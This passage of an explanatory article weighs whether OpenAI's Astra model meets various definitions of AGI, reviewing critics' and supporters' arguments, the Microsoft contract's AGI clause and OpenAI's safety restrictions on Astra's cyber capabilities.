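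OpenAI's list doesn't include a score for Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage. The notes Astra keeps in Codex would probably not help, because the testers switch tools off. Forrester, a market research firm, writes that whatever Astra learns in a game "dies with the run". If Astra also gets zero for storage, it can't reach the 100% that counts as AGI.

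Under OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people, and Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is far short of even equalling freelancers. If the charter includes physical work, even an AI that did all desk work perfectly might not qualify. Dingel and Neiman estimate that the jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, just short of "most", although doing the desk work in other jobs might take an AI past half.

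The coffee and kitchen tests require a robot, and Astra isn't one. Astra could control a robot, as earlier chatbots did for Andon Labs, but OpenAI's launch results include no such trial. Even Figure's robots, which had trained for their chores, often failed in unfamiliar homes, so a general-purpose model would be unlikely to do better by planning alone.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What the verdict turns on |
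|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2023 grid | Undecided; no if physical tasks count | Excluded physical tasks, and missing comparisons with skilled people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Probably not | Memory, which the test includes but nobody has scored for Astra |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Poor results on desk work, which the charter includes |
| Coffee or kitchen test | No | Physical tasks, which the other tests exclude; no trial with a robot |

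Excluding physical tasks therefore changes Astra's result on DeepMind's grid, but not on the psychometric score or the charter, because Astra falls short of those two, or probably does, even on work that needs no body. Critics who mention only that Astra can't make coffee leave out this stronger argument.

### Premature or misleading

Critics said the September claims were premature or misleading, two complaints that are easy to confuse. A claim is premature if the system doesn't meet the speaker's own definition of AGI, and misleading if the system meets that definition but listeners take the claim to mean something more.

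Brockman's claim was premature if he meant the charter. Huang's would be premature by the standard he accepted in March, since Astra is not known to have founded a billion-dollar company. Without a definition, though, the September post can't be called premature. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it against.

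The claim that an AGI "era" has begun is even harder to check. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era though it lacked some features of later ones. Astra might be similar, and Bauschard settles on calling it "proto-AGI". But people could identify the start of the smartphone era only after seeing what followed. In September 2026, the claim that the AGI era had begun was a forecast, and the scores on OpenAI's list are only indirect evidence for it.

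Forrester's claim is the best example of one that isn't premature. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, long before Astra existed, and defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. AGI at the lowest of its four stages, "competent AGI", works within one domain under close supervision. Forrester concluded that Astra meets this standard, though it barely meets two of the three criteria.

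Writing the criteria down first is much better practice than Huang's. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Forrester says Astra wrote software tools while playing the games on the standard set-up. But ARC Prize saw this in a separate trial, where Astra could run its own code and the people in the comparison could not. Still, a model that can write tools when it has somewhere to run them meets a reasonable version of the criterion.

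"AGI is here" could mislead somebody who reads only Forrester's headline. A system that needs close supervision and works in one domain sounds like a good assistant, and few people would call it general. A manager who dismissed the bookkeeper after reading the headline would have misunderstood a claim that was true under its own definition of AGI.

News reports made a misunderstanding more likely by describing OpenAI's standard in different ways. Information Age quoted the charter's "most economically valuable work". The Next Web used another of OpenAI's definitions, "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2026), in its article on the launch, said that OpenAI had once defined AGI as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. Someone who read Fortune's version and then heard that AGI had arrived could reasonably conclude that machines could now do physical jobs such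 as roof repair.

Critics can also raise the standard. Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Forrester objects that several of them look more like superintelligence, and it is right that hardly any adults could both write a Pulitzer-winning book and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Astra probably fails that standard too because of its memory, so he could have used it instead.

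### The argument that AGI is already here

Other researchers think that AGI arrived well before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim in a 2023 essay that Morris and colleagues included among their nine definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based it on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and Musser sets out the reasoning behind it. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Predicting the next word of a text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. A system that masters language can therefore attempt an open-ended set of requests, and can use other software where it is weak.

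On this account, a body adds nothing essential because the generality comes from language. But users can ask for more than the system can do. A chatbot asked to clear the table will probably reply with sensible instructions, but it can't clear the table. Andon Labs' chatbots understood a request to deliver butter and then planned routes through walls. Musser also points out that people's general abilities don't depend on language in this way, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

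The essay gives little support to Brockman or Huang. If language made machines general, AGI had arrived by 2023, and Astra only raised the level of performance. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing for him that he couldn't do himself more slowly, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also argue that machines have reached general intelligence, in a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, once people make fair comparisons and "avoid anthropocentric biases".

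Requiring a body is an obvious candidate for such a bias, since nobody requires a paralysed person to move before calling them intelligent. This is a good argument against making a body a condition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system without one can do most people's jobs. It also doesn't excuse failures at tasks that need no body, such as remembering last week's instructions.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer the comment in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, not success on a fixed set of tasks. They also distrust the Turing test, which Chen and colleagues count as evidence, because programs have passed versions of it by exploiting gullible judges. The term's history supports them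 at least in part, since Gubrud's 1997 examples included running a mine.

They also argue that similar behaviour can have different causes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

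Someone who only wants a finished spreadsheet needn't care how the model produced it. The method matters more when nobody checks the work, because a model running a shop will sometimes pay a false invoice if it fails to detect that the evidence is thin. This weakness is a stronger objection to claims about autonomy than to claims about intelligence.

Other arguments in the reply have become less convincing or were weak from the start. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down early AI proofs as a rapid recombination of existing techniques. OpenAI has since reported that Astra improved part of a result about gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than 80 years. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years, and argue that such modest returns are hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But if weak links hold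 the economy back, even a very capable AI could have a small effect at first.

### What depended on the word

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have had contractual consequences, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI and set out a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. In February 2026, the two companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. In April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026), who traced these changes, took the new terms to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

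OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* adds that total payments are capped and that Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. By September, OpenAI could therefore call Astra AGI, even in a loose sense, without changing what it owed Microsoft.

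The term "AGI" may still have financial value. Walsh agreed with Altman that it is a marketing term but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. OpenAI was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public. Huang's post linked the arrival of AGI to the number of Nvidia processors OpenAI had used and to the 400,000 still to come, which gave investors and customers a reason to expect further orders.

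OpenAI's decisions about Astra's safety did not visibly depend on whether the model was AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to do more testing after it found that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because of that finding.
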